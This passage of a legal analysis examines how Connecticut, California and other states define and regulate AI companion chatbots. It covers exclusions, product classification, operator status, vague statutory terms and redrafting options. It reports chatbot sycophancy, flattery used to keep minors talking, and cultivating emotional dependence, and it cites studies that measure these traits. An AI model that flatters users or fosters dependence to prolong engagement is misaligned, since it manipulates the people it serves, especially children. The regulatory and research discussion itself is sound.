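The game exclusion depends on what a character can discuss. Suppose a knight in a fantasy game talks about quests. If a player tells the knight he wants to hurt himself and the knight discusses it with him, even kindly, the chatbot can discuss self-harm and the exclusion no longer applies. A strict court might reach the same result even if the knight only gave a crisis line number, which would penalise the developer for a sensible response. The developer could avoid this by having separate software detect such messages and display a fixed notice.

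A language model can discuss almost anything unless other software stops it, so "cannot" must refer to the finished game, including its filters. The act doesn't specify whether the exclusion still applies if a determined player gets past the filter once. Even without the exclusion, the knight fails the main test for a companion if he forgets each player at the end of a session.

### California's shorter list

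California's Senate Bill 243 has only three exclusions, for business and service bots, game characters and voice devices. Its business exclusion has no marketing condition, but it doesn't mention education, patient care or financial services. Its voice exclusion requires that a device not produce outputs likely to elicit "emotional responses", whereas Connecticut's refers to "emotional attachment". Connecticut's condition is easier to meet, because a speaker that tells a joke can elicit an emotional response without creating attachment.

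With fewer exclusions, more depends on California's requirement that a companion be capable of meeting social needs. Mondaq (2026) warns that the difference between a companion and a purely functional chatbot may not always be clear and advises companies to check any tool that adapts to its users or personalises its conversations.

Senate Bill 1119, the child safety law of September 2026, keeps the three exclusions (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). For universities and workplaces, it excludes the institution from the definition of an operator rather than the chatbot from the definition of a companion. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of a nearly identical bill, shows that the workplace exemption at first covered only employers and their employees. The final text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, covers any entity that provides a chatbot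 exclusively to "employees, contractors, or other personnel" for work. A hospital can therefore provide such a chatbot to agency nurses as well as its own staff without losing the exemption.

The education exemption covers only postsecondary institutions, so a high school that gives its pupils a general assistant isn't exempt. Both exemptions apply only to the new child safety chapter, so if a university's assistant is a companion, the university still needs the suicide protocol that Senate Bill 243 requires.

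Connecticut similarly excludes workplace use by defining a "user" as someone who uses a companion "for personal use". An employee who drafts reports with a company's assistant is not a user, so the company has no companion duties toward her. Universities don't have this protection, because a student may well use a university's assistant for personal conversation, and an assistant that discusses anything does not qualify as a narrowly tailored curriculum tool.

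### Eight products under the Connecticut act

To be covered, a product must give adaptive, human-like responses, be able to sustain a relationship, fall under no exclusion, and be used by someone for personal purposes. The results below come from applying the statutory text to typical versions of each product, and a court could disagree with the less certain results.

| Product | Able to sustain a relationship? | Relevant exclusion | Companion in Connecticut? | Certainty | Companion in California? |
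|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline support bot | Arguable | Business and service; narrow task | No | High | No |
| General assistant with memory | Very likely | None | Yes | Fairly high | Probably |
| Same assistant without memory | No | None needed | No | Fairly high | Probably not |
| Coding assistant | Arguable | Business and service; narrow task | No | Fairly high | Probably not |
| Maths tutor sold to parents | Probably | Curriculum tool; narrow task | Probably not | Moderate | Unclear |
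| Wellness app | Probably | Narrow task, if mental health is secondary | Unclear | Low | Unclear, but more likely |
| Smart speaker for timers and music | No | Voice device | No | High | No |
| Romantic companion app | Yes | None | Yes | Very high | Yes |

Two exclusions cover an **airline support bot** as long as it keeps to flights and baggage. They apply even if the bot sustains a relationship with a customer, which someone could argue because it gives adaptive responses and may remember the customer's earlier complaints.

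A **general assistant with memory** very likely meets the main test, as does the assistant that asked about the job interview. The business exclusion requires that a product be used *only* for the listed purposes, and consumers use general assistants for many other things, such as recipes and advice about heartbreak, even if the maker calls the product a productivity tool. The assistant is not narrow in scope either. The company could still argue that "relationship" should be read narrowly.

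**The same assistant without memory.** This version fails the main test because it keeps no memory between sessions. The result is less certain if users can resume last week's conversation, because the assistant then has access to the earlier messages. Under California's Senate Bill 1119, stored conversations that users aged sixteen and seventeen can choose to continue don't count as persistent memory, provided that the operator doesn't use them to build lasting profiles. Connecticut has no such rule, so a company that wants to be sure of staying outside the definition should not let users resume old conversations.

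A company that relied on an inaccurate summary could misclassify the assistant without memory. On 7 May, DLA Piper (2026) presented the committee's broader definition as the law's, although the Senate had replaced it on 21 April. The broader definition would have covered the assistant unless an exclusion applied.

**Coding assistant.** The assistant remembers a programmer's project and preferred style, which is a relationship only in a loose sense. It also provides technical assistance and has a discrete function. The main risk is that many coding assistants run on general models and will answer a question about loneliness. A developer can reduce the risk by instructing the model to decline such questions. A programmer who uses the assistant for her job is not a "user" under the act.

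Suppose a maths tutoring chatbot remembers that a pupil struggles with fractions and praises her when she improves. If it follows the school syllabus and steers her back to maths when she wanders off, it probably qualifies as a curriculum tool, provided that the pupil's home counts as an "instructional setting". If the home doesn't count, the tutor can rely on the exclusion for narrow task tools. A language tutor is harder to classify. Someone learning Italian for pleasure needs to practise talking about her family, work and weekend, so a good tutor is designed for open-ended conversation. If it also remembers what she told it last time, it could well be a companion.

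**Wellness app.** Like the running coach in the earlier example, an app that coaches people on sleep and exercise can rely on the exclusion for narrow task tools, but an app that mainly helps people with anxiety can't. Many apps do both, and the act doesn't explain how to identify a primary function. Suppose 40% of an app's conversations are about stress, 30% about sleep and 30% about exercise. Stress is the most common subject, but most of the conversations are about something else. The company might also advertise a different function from the one people use most.

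The health exclusion is unlikely to exempt wellness apps, because they often have a name and a friendly personality. The act's rules on minors also suggest that the legislature expected some mental health chatbots to count as companions. Those rules let an operator offer minors mental health services through a companion that is "designed to deliver" them, if its developers use clinical best practices and meet several other conditions.

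**Smart speaker.** A speaker that sets timers and plays music falls outside the main test, and the exclusion confirms that result. The answer changes if the manufacturer adds a conversational assistant that remembers its owner. The exclusion covers only stand-alone devices, so a phone app with the same assistant couldn't use it in any case.

A **romantic companion app** has a persona that remembers the user and expresses affection, which is what the act targets. None of the exclusions plausibly applies.

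California's text reverses none of these results outright, but it makes the tutor and the wellness app harder to classify. It has no exclusion for curriculum tools, health support or narrow tasks, so the providers of both products would have to argue that their chatbots don't meet social needs. A California legislative committee counted mentoring among those needs, which weakens the argument for the tutor. The argument for the wellness app is good if the app only counts steps, but weak if it comforts people after a bad day. A sleep coach that is fairly likely to be excluded in Connecticut could therefore count as a companion in California if its manner is warm enough.

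### Who is the operator when a company builds on another's model

Many companion apps run on a model that another company trained. Suppose a start-up buys access to a large laboratory's model, writes a virtual girlfriend persona and builds an app around it. The start-up decides what the model is for, what the app looks like and where people can use it. The laboratory decides none of these alone, so the upstream clause exempts it. The start-up is the operator because it provides the companion to users.

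The duties therefore fall on the company with less control over the model. The start-up can write instructions, filter messages and block replies, but it may be unable to retrain the model. It depends partly on the laboratory's safety training to prevent outputs that encourage suicide, so it has good reason to ask for contractual promises about that training.

The exemption applies only "to the extent" that the laboratory leaves these decisions to others. If the laboratory also offers its own assistant with memory, it controls every part of that product, so it is the operator.

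The law is less clear about a finished product sold under another brand. Suppose a supplier designs a companion's persona and interface, and a radio station puts it on its website under the station's logo. The supplier alone determines the interface, while the station chooses the deployment context. In ordinary English, "does not solely determine" A, B or C means solely determining none of them, so the supplier would lose the exemption. The supplier could argue that sharing one of the three decisions is enough to keep the exemption. If that argument fails and the supplier runs the software, both companies could be operators, because the station provides the companion and the supplier operates it.

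The clause is in the wrong definition. It excludes an "individual or entity" from the definition of an artificial intelligence companion, but that definition covers only a "form of artificial intelligence", so the clause, read literally, has no effect. A court would probably avoid that result by excluding the supplier from the definition of an operator instead, which is almost certainly what the legislature meant.

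The court could instead exclude the supplied model or system itself from the definition of a companion, but that would be much too broad. The start-up's app consists largely of the laboratory's system, so there might be no companion left to regulate, in which case nobody would have to provide the protocol.

The start-up might also try to use the clause for itself, arguing that it provides a system to "another individual", its customer, and doesn't solely determine the use case if customers invent their own characters. This argument should fail because the clause mentions "end users" separately, which suggests that "another individual" means a business customer, not the person chatting. The legislature could remove most of these problems by moving the exemption to the definition of an operator, where California put its exemptions for universities and workplaces.

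California has no upstream clause. Senate Bill 243 defines an operator as someone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state, and a laboratory that sells only to businesses can argue that it offers users no platform. Senate Bill 1119 drops the word "platform", but the laboratory can still argue that the start-up makes the chatbot available. The result is probably the same as in Connecticut, though California's text supports it less clearly.

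### Whether ordinary tools are covered

CCIA was commenting on the raised bill when it warned about support chatbots, productivity tools and wellness apps. That bill covered only chatbots that showed three behaviours, including asking unprompted questions about emotions. A chatbot that "answers support questions" does not show all three, and the bill also excluded customer service.

The warning about productivity tools was nearly as weak. Few of them ask unprompted questions about feelings, and the Connecticut General Assembly's raised bill also excluded any system "primarily designed to provide, and marketed as providing, efficiency improvements" or research or technical assistance. The exclusion could have covered even a general assistant if its maker designed and marketed it mainly for work.

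CCIA came closest to being right about wellness apps, but its example was poor. It described apps that "respond to user prompts about goals or progress", and an app that only responds doesn't ask unprompted questions. An app that asks each morning how the user feels could have met the definition if it also remembered the answers and kept the conversation going.

The warning about support bots is still wrong under the final act for any bot that handles only support. The warning about productivity tools is now more justified. A chatbot no longer has to ask unprompted questions to count as a companion, and the act's business exclusion covers tools used "only" for the listed purposes, whereas the raised bill's exclusion required only that a tool be "primarily" designed for efficiency or assistance. A general assistant sold for office work had a good chance of escaping the raised bill, but it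 is probably a companion under the act if consumers use it at home. The act still doesn't cover a spreadsheet tool with a chat window. The main definition is now broader for wellness apps, but the act adds an exclusion for those that have little to do with mental health.

CCIA also predicted that companies would limit features instead of complying. Some probably will, since an airline loses very little by removing small talk from its support bot. The maker of a general assistant would lose much more by removing memory, because people value an assistant that remembers them, so it is more likely to keep the feature and accept the duties.

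## Which criteria are subjective, and what can be done about them

The maker of a language tutor or a sleep coach may be unable to tell whether its product is a companion. If the product is covered, the operator must also decide, for example, how much praise is excessive and whether a user is probably a minor. Trade associations call such criteria subjective, because the result depends on who applies them. They usually also complain that the terms are too broad and that compliance costs too much.

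### Broad, vague and costly terms

A term is vague if it leaves informed people unsure what it covers, which is different from being broad. "Any software that accepts typed text" is extremely broad but hardly vague. A duty can also be narrow and clear but expensive to carry out.

The three faults need different fixes. A legislature can narrow a broad term, define a vague one, and reduce or delay a costly duty. A clearer definition doesn't help a company that understands its duty but objects to the cost of complying.

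CCIA's letter on Connecticut's raised bill mixes objections to subjectivity with objections to cost. Under a heading about subjective definitions, it argued that a protocol for detecting suicidal users might require constant monitoring of conversations, which small firms could not afford. That is mostly an objection to cost, as is its objection to reminders "at least once hourly". The phrase is clear, but CCIA thought users would ignore the reminders as they ignore cookie notices.

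TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, similarly made two different complaints about the definition in California's Senate Bill 243 in a July 2025 letter. According to PYMNTS's *California Advances Bill Regulating AI Companions Amid Concerns Over Mental Health Issues*, TechNet objected that the definition was too broad because it would include general-purpose models. It also questioned the definition's clarity, asking whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview would be meeting "a user's social needs". The example isn't very strong, because interview practice serves a person's career. A chatbot that also calms a nervous applicant would be harder to classify.

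| Phrase | Where it appears | Complaint that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| "prioritizing validation" of the user above accuracy or safety | Connecticut's earlier bills | Vague, except where the user is wrong about a fact |
| "excessively praising" | Connecticut's final act | Vague |
| "likely to elicit emotional attachment" | Connecticut's final act, in the exclusion for voice devices | Vague, but with little effect |
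| "specific and substantial danger" | Connecticut's earlier bills and final act | Somewhat vague, but courts know similar wording |
| "reason to believe" that a user is a minor | Connecticut's final act | Costly, and uncertain in some cases |
| "meeting a user's social needs" | California's Senate Bill 243 | Broad and vague |
| Reminders "at least once hourly" | Connecticut's earlier bills; for minors only in the final act | Costly |

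### The case for and against flexible wording

The most careful complaint about vagueness concerns Washington's House Bill 2225. *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objects to the phrases "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment". It argues that courts would have to judge tone, context and intent and would reach inconsistent results, so operators would restrict harmless conversations as well. It prefers testable duties, such as the bill's requirements to tell users that the chatbot isn't human and to have a protocol for suicidal users.

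The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another think tank, made a similar distinction in *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*. It found disclosure rules and limits on gambling-like rewards reasonable, but criticised a North Carolina bill that would have given platforms a "duty of loyalty" to users. Courts have long applied such duties to trustees and company directors, but ITIF argued that no case law explains what a chatbot operator would owe.

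Supporters of these laws have mostly responded by describing the harm. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote Senate Bill 243, replied to TechNet that its opposition was itself too broad and that California could keep the benefits of chatbots while protecting vulnerable people. At the same press conference, Megan Garcia spoke about her son Sewell Setzer, who took his own life at fourteen after forming a relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. She said the chatbot never sent him to a crisis line or told him it was an AI, according to StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025). Her account strongly supports the two duties that the Reason Foundation considers concrete, but neither it nor Padilla's reply explains what "social needs" means.

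A better defence of flexible wording is that companies can use a precise list to see what is still allowed. If a law bans chatbots from saying "please don't go", a developer can train its chatbot to say instead that it was just about to share a secret.

The industry is also divided. OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported California's Senate Bill 1119 on the day Governor Newsom signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer*. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had earlier proposed a ballot measure on chatbots. But a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the parallel Assembly Bill 2023 unless the legislature made it less prescriptive, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The American Innovators Network said the bill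 would cost start-ups too much. Several child-safety groups wanted it to be stricter.

OpenAI's support shows that one large developer can accept Senate Bill 1119, but not that the law is clear. A large company can pay for lawyers, audits and age checks more easily than a start-up. OpenAI was also defending a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, after whom the law is named.

### What the disputed phrases require

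Connecticut's committee bill would have barred operators from offering minors a companion foreseeably capable of "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs, preferences or desires" above accuracy or safety. If a fifteen-year-old writes that she can safely stop taking insulin and the chatbot agrees, the phrase plainly applies. But if she wants to quit the violin and the chatbot calls that a good decision, there is no fact to check the reply against. CCIA was right that companies couldn't classify every such reply in advance.

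The word "capable" was the bigger problem because it made the rule broad rather than vague. Nearly every language model sometimes agrees with a user who is wrong, so a cautious operator might have had to exclude minors altogether. The Senate removed the phrase about validation and instead required the preventive measures described earlier.

Defining a vague word doesn't always make it easier to apply. The April 2026 version of Assembly Bill 2023 defined a chatbot as "sycophantic" if it validated a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and as "excessively sycophantic" if this was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices. A company would have had to judge purpose, effect and degree of impairment instead of one adjective, though its lawyers would at least have known what evidence to collect.

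The Connecticut General Assembly's final act lists "excessively praising" among manipulative techniques "intended to extend interaction" with a minor. The phrase "excessively praising" is vague on its own, since one person may find "Great question!" after every message excessive while another finds it polite. But the act prohibits such praise only when it is used for that purpose. An instruction to compliment users whenever they seem about to leave would be good evidence of the intention, as would an internal experiment showing that flattery lengthened conversations, if the company then kept the flattery for that reason.

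Unplanned flattery is harder to deal with. The California committee explains that models can become sycophantic when developers train them on human feedback, because people tend to reward agreement. An operator that never noticed the flattery didn't intend it, but one that noticed, saw usage rise and did nothing could be accused of intending it. The act doesn't specify whether this counts as intent.

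The operator also needs only to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards", so a single overly flattering reply isn't necessarily a breach. This gives operators limited protection, because there is no obvious industry standard for how much a chatbot may praise a teenager.

The phrase "likely to elicit emotional attachment" rarely changes a result, because the exclusion for voice devices adds little to the main test. "Inappropriate emotional dependence" matters more, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the act defines neither this phrase nor "disordered eating". However, the phrase comes at the end of a list that includes isolating a minor from family or friends and making the minor rely exclusively on the companion for emotional support. Courts usually read a general phrase in that position as covering things of the same kind. A chatbot that tells a boy his friends will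 never understand him is therefore probably fostering dependence, though looking forward to an evening chat probably doesn't make him "dependent".

CCIA called "specific and substantial" danger "inherently subjective" and said companies might struggle to tell imminent threats from speculative ones. Since 1978, federal law has protected civil servants who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, when it might occur and how serious it would be. A Connecticut court could consider the same factors, though it wouldn't have to follow that case.

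Connecticut's phrase also includes "due to a catastrophic risk", which the act defines by number of victims and dollar amount. Protection depends on whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe the danger was real, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether it is before protecting the employee. CCIA had a much better case against the earlier duty to "immediately take action to eliminate such danger", which the Senate removed. It would have required a developer to judge both the danger and the remedy, and it didn't indicate how fast "immediately" was.

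### When an operator has reason to believe that a user is a minor

The raised bill protected operators that had "reasonably" determined that a user was an adult. CCIA objected that it gave them no objective way to show this, so they would in effect have to verify everyone's age. It cited a 2022 review by France's data protection authority, which found no existing method that combined reliability, coverage of the whole population and respect for privacy. The Reason Foundation raised a related objection to Washington's bill, predicting that operators unsure how to establish what they "know" about a user's age would collect too much personal information or restrict everybody.

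Connecticut's final act applies when an operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under eighteen. In American tort law, "reason to know" depends on information a person already has, while "should know" can include a duty to find out. If courts treat "reason to believe" like "reason to know", an operator doesn't have to check ages but can't ignore evidence it already has. The Future of Privacy Forum likewise thinks "reason to believe" may require operators to consider contextual signals.

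For example, an account holder gives his age as 34. One evening he asks for help with ninth-grade biology, which a parent might do. The next evening he complains about detention and mentions that he turns fifteen on Saturday. A person who read both conversations would conclude that a child was using the account. But perhaps nobody at the company read them, and the act doesn't specify whether an operator "has" a reason that appears only in stored chats nobody has read. If unread chats count, operators may have to scan conversations for signs of age, which is expensive and intrusive.

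The act also gives operators a defence to the rules on harmful conversations with minors if they had reason to believe, "before providing" the companion, that the user was an adult. Under a literal reading, a false birth date at sign-up could protect the operator permanently, whatever the user said afterwards. A court might avoid this result by treating each new session as providing the companion again. The defence doesn't apply to the separate duty to offer tools for managing screen time.

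### Which of CCIA's objections the final text met

The final act answered several of CCIA's complaints, but it also introduced new phrases that are open to the same criticism.

| CCIA's objection to the raised bill | Connecticut's final act |
|---|---|
| "Prioritizing validation" is too subjective | Removed; "excessively praising" added, but only as a technique intended to prolong use |
| "Immediately take action to eliminate such danger" is unclear | Removed |
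| "Specific and substantial danger" is undefined | Kept |
| "Reasonable internal process" is imprecise | Kept, with "reasonable updates" to the employee |
| Detecting suicidal users may require invasive monitoring | Limited to expressions "clearly indicating" a risk; detection must use undefined "evidence-based methods" |
| Operators can't show that they "reasonably" determined a user's age | Replaced by "knew, or had reason to believe" |
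| Frequent notices annoy users and don't work | Needed only if a reasonable person would be misled; a permanent label is enough |
| "Marked and detectable" synthetic content is undefined | Replaced by a duty to embed data about a file's origin |

The Senate also dropped one of the most testable criteria in the committee's bill, a ban on giving rewards or affirmations on a "variable ratio" or "variable interval" schedule designed to maximise a minor's time with the companion. Psychologists use these terms for rewards that come after an unpredictable number of actions or an unpredictable time, as on a slot machine. An engineer can check a product's code for such a schedule, but can't determine from the code whether a user's dependence is "inappropriate".

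### Rules, standards and the vagueness test

A law can be unconstitutionally vague. The due process clauses of the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments require a law to give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it prohibits and to be definite enough to prevent arbitrary enforcement. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by.

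Courts accept much more vagueness in most business regulation. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said the vagueness test is less strict for economic rules and civil penalties, and stricter where a law threatens free speech. It also said that a requirement of intent can make a law clearer.

Most of this favours Connecticut, because the companion rules regulate businesses, carry civil penalties and require intent for the listed manipulative techniques. Speech is the main risk, since the rules on minors concern what a chatbot may say. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected Character.AI's free-speech defence in Garcia's lawsuit, as PYMNTS notes, but that was an early ruling by one trial court.

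The Constitution doesn't require every law to be as exact as a speed limit. Lawyers call a speed limit a rule, because the legislature decides in advance what drivers may do. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because a judge or jury decides afterwards whether the driver was careful enough. A rule is easier to follow but fits some cases badly. Driving at the speed limit may be dangerous in fog, and driving above it may be harmless on an empty road.

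"Reasonable care" is no more precise than "excessively praising", but it works better because courts have applied it to drivers, doctors and shopkeepers for more than a century, and insurers and professional bodies have turned their decisions into practical advice. Connecticut's own trade practices law prohibits "unfair" conduct in similarly general terms. Courts, insurers and professional bodies have no comparable experience with flattery by chatbots, so the first few operators the Attorney General sues would bear the legal costs of establishing what counts as excessive.

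The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so a rule is worth writing when the same situation arises often. By that argument, laws should mostly use rules for AI companions, because the same kinds of conversation happen millions of times. But chatbots change quickly, and a rule written for current products may not cover later ones.

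### Court challenges in 2026

No court appears to have ruled on whether a companion chatbot law is too vague. The closest decision concerns Arkansas's Act 900, which bars social media companies from using practices meant to "evoke any addiction or compulsive behaviors" in minors. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, asked how many times a day a user could check an account before the checking became compulsive, according to Conduit News' *Internet group files another federal suit over Arkansas social media laws* (2025). In 2026 a federal district court found that NetChoice was likely to win its vagueness challenge to that provision and temporarily blocked the law, as Biometric Update's *NetChoice wins in Arkansas, but faces forever war against age assurance* reports.

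The preliminary ruling in Arkansas suggests that Connecticut's "inappropriate emotional dependence" may also be open to challenge, because it too depends on a user's state of mind. But Connecticut's act lists techniques and requires intent, which gives operators some guidance, and the Arkansas ruling doesn't bind courts in Connecticut.

Morrison Foerster's *The Youth Panic Playbook* (2026) describes another pending test, a challenge to a South Carolina law signed on 5 February 2026. The law requires online services to take "reasonable care" to prevent harms to minors such as "compulsive usage" and "severe emotional distress". It took effect at once, and NetChoice sued four days later. In its complaint, NetChoice (2026) called these directives vague and said thousands of websites had no chance to work out what they meant. The case could affect chatbot laws, because Assembly Bill 2023 used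 similar concepts, including severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child". It could also show whether courts will uphold a list of vague harms if the law asks for "reasonable care" to prevent them.

The AI developer xAI has brought two suits more closely related to chatbots, though neither challenges a law that regulates how chatbots form relationships. In one, it called Colorado's AI Act "unconstitutionally vague" (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). That act concerns discrimination by high-risk systems, and the legislature amended it on 15 May 2026 (Mondaq, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*). In late July, xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on tools that make fake nude images of real people. The ban affects xAI's Grok chatbot and image generator (Levy and Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk's xAI sues Minnesota over its first-in-the-nation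 law banning 'nudification' technology*).

### Whether the traits can be measured

Excessive flattery is a less subjective criterion than it looks if most people agree on which replies contain it. Researchers can test for agreement by asking several people to label the same replies separately and comparing their answers.

Some related traits, such as sycophancy, can be measured. The California committee cites a study by Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford, published in *Science* in March 2026, which found that chatbots validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people responding to the same kinds of problem. Even one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. These findings support the case for regulating sycophancy, but they don't establish where the legal limit should be. If people validated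 such behaviour in 40 cases out of 100, chatbots would do so in about 60, and a court would still have to decide whether 45 was too many.

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues tested several chatbots for 14 human-like behaviours, such as expressing empathy or claiming personal experiences. Simulated users talked to the chatbots, and automated graders looked for the behaviours in their replies. A separate experiment with 1,101 people supported the link between these behaviours and how human the chatbot seemed. Most of the behaviours appeared only after several exchanges, so a company that tests single replies could miss them.

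Automated graders matter because no company can pay people to read millions of conversations. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4's choice of the better of two chatbot answers matched human judges' choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Their judges compared general quality, though, which is a different task from deciding whether praise is excessive.

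A high rate of agreement can hide disagreement about the rare replies that a law is meant to catch. For example, two people might label 200 replies, each marking 40 as excessive praise, and give the same label to 170 replies, or 85%. But both would have marked the same reply as excessive praise in only 25 cases, and in another 30 only one of them would have.

Researchers correct for lucky agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

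kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, each person marks 20% of replies as excessive, so they would agree by chance 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of the time. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53, which researchers usually call moderate agreement.

Strong agreement among ordinary people who had read only the statute would help a state answer the claim that companies must guess what it means. Judges already accept consumer surveys in trademark cases as evidence of how the public understands a name or logo. Agreement among trained raters would be much weaker evidence, because it might come from a researcher's detailed instructions rather than from the clarity of the statute.

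Agreement between a person and an automated grader proves even less about whether the law gives fair notice, since both may apply the same misreading of it. Such agreement would be more useful to an operator defending itself, as evidence that it had a workable way to find and reduce prohibited replies. Low agreement wouldn't necessarily make the law void, because a standard can be hard to apply in borderline cases and still be clear in central ones. Agreement studies also can't prove that an operator intended to keep a child talking.

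### Six ways to redraft the clauses

The clauses below are illustrations for Connecticut's act and don't come from any existing bill. Each makes the law more predictable, at some cost.

A legislature can replace a judgment about tone with **observable features**. Instead of prohibiting excessive praise, the act could provide:

> No operator shall configure an artificial intelligence companion to give points, gifts or unlocked content at unpredictable intervals to a user under eighteen, or to respond with praise or a request to stay when a user says goodbye.

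A tester could send the companion a thousand goodbyes and count how often it protests. But the clause would not cover a chatbot that flatters a child for an hour and then lets the child leave.

**Presumptions** suit facts that are hard to prove directly, such as what an operator had reason to believe about age:

> An operator is presumed to have reason to believe that a user is under eighteen if the user has said so, if a parent's account is linked to the user's, or if the operator has classified the user as a minor for any purpose. The operator may rebut the presumption with the result of a reliable age check.

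The last condition would stop a company from treating a user as fourteen for advertising and as an adult for safety. A careful fourteen-year-old who never mentions his age would still go undetected.

**Examples** can give shape to a phrase such as "inappropriate emotional dependence", especially if they show what is allowed as well:

> "Inappropriate emotional dependence" includes reliance that a companion encourages by telling a user that only it understands them, or that they do not need their friends. Expressing sympathy, or remembering an event the user mentioned, does not by itself encourage such dependence.

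This keeps some flexibility for new techniques, because "includes" leaves the list open. Operators would still have to judge any case that falls between the two sets of examples.

**Guidance from a regulator** would help most with technical terms. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that operators may not know which detection tools count as "evidence-based methods". The companion sections give no agency express power to tell them, but the legislature could add one:

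> The Commissioner of Public Health shall publish a list of methods that satisfy this section by 1 July 2027 and review it every year. The Attorney General may not seek a penalty for conduct that followed the list in force at the time.

The Commissioner can update a list faster than the legislature can amend a statute. But the department would need staff who understand both suicide prevention and language models, and a slow review could leave operators using outdated methods.

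A **cure period** gives a company time to correct a mistake before the state sues. Connecticut's act lets the Attorney General offer sixty days to companies that break its rules on automated employment decisions, for violations up to the end of 2027, but there is no such provision for companions. It could add:

> For a first failure to post a protocol or display a notice, the Attorney General shall give the operator sixty days to correct the failure before bringing an action, unless a user has suffered injury as a result.

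A cure period shouldn't cover the harms that the rules on minors are meant to prevent. A company can easily correct a missing web page in sixty days, but not a conversation that encouraged a child to starve herself.

A **safe harbour** protects a company that has taken specified steps. CCIA wanted any safe harbour to have predictable approval times, clear documentation requirements and protection against later second-guessing. The Reason Foundation proposed a defence for operators that take "reasonable steps" to disclose that the chatbot is AI, stop it from claiming to be human and refer suicidal users to help. That wording leaves operators to judge what is reasonable. Connecticut already requires all three steps, so an operator that took them could use the defence to escape the harder rules on manipulation, unless the legislature excluded those rules from the defence.

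A safe harbour would be fairer if it required evidence about the conduct that it excuses:

> An operator has not violated the provisions on manipulative techniques if it meets two conditions. First, within the previous six months, an independent auditor must have tested at least 2,000 simulated conversations with minors by a published method and found a listed technique in no more than 0.5 per cent of them. Second, the operator must have promptly corrected every fault found. This protection does not apply to a technique the operator intended to use.

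An operator would know in advance what to test and what result it needed, but the legislature would be accepting some failures. At the permitted rate, a companion that had a million conversations a day with minors could use a listed technique in 5,000 of them and still be protected.

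## How coverage changes over time and between jurisdictions

A company's legal status can change when it extends a training run, reaches the end of its accounting year or switches on a feature. The dates differ between jurisdictions, and the definitions may also change. A fictional company, Fernhill, illustrates the timing.

### One company from 2027 to 2028

Fernhill sells AI models in the European Union and in all four states with frontier laws. In February 2027 its board approves a model that will take 9.2 × 10^25 operations to train, with 7.2 × 10^25 for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Fernhill's 25,000 chips together perform 10^19 operations a second in practice. The dates below are calculated from that speed and assume that no law changes.

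| Date | Event | What begins to apply | Record that proves the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Board approves the run | EU: duty to notify the European Commission by 15 February | Board minutes; compute budget |
| 1 March 2027 | Training starts | Nothing new | Training logs; chip invoices |
| 8 June 2027 | Managers extend reinforcement learning, raising the planned total to 1.07 × 10^26 | California and Connecticut: whistleblower rules. California and New York: incident reporting. Illinois: frontier developer status, on the likelier reading | Dated decision; revised chip booking |
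| 24 June 2027 | Total passes 10^26 | Illinois: frontier developer status, on a literal reading | Training logs |
| 1 September 2027 | Fernhill releases the model and an assistant without memory | California and New York: transparency report. New York: Article 48's limits on chatbots for possible minors. EU: public summary of training data | Dated web pages; release log |
| 1 January 2028 | Group revenue for 2027 was $520 million | All four states: large frontier developer status. EU: no change | Monthly group accounts; list of affiliates |
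| 2 October 2028 | The assistant gains memory | Connecticut: companion rules, very likely. California: companion rules, probably. Illinois and EU: no change | Log of when the feature became active in each state |

EU law applies first because its threshold is ten times lower. Fernhill's training run passes 10^25 operations on 12 March, but Fernhill has to notify the Commission earlier because it knows in February that the run will pass it.

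If the board had approved the longer run in February, Fernhill would have been a frontier developer in Connecticut from 1 February and in California and New York from 1 March. An attorney general might therefore ask whether the June extension was new. The original plan needed the chips only until about 15 June, so a contract reserving them until early July would suggest that the extension was already planned.

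Fernhill gets no time to adjust once it meets the revenue test. Connecticut requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting process by 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for companies that become large afterwards, so Fernhill needs the process on its first day as a large developer. California's Senate Bill 53 has no transition period for the risk framework either, so a company with $480 million of revenue in November should already be writing one.

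Fernhill released its model while its revenue was still below the threshold. Under AGORA's copy of the California law, it doesn't have to publish summaries of its risk assessments until it next deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. But its framework must cover the existing model from January, and must explain how Fernhill decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. A large developer therefore helps set the criteria for when it must report, and it risks a penalty if it doesn't follow them.

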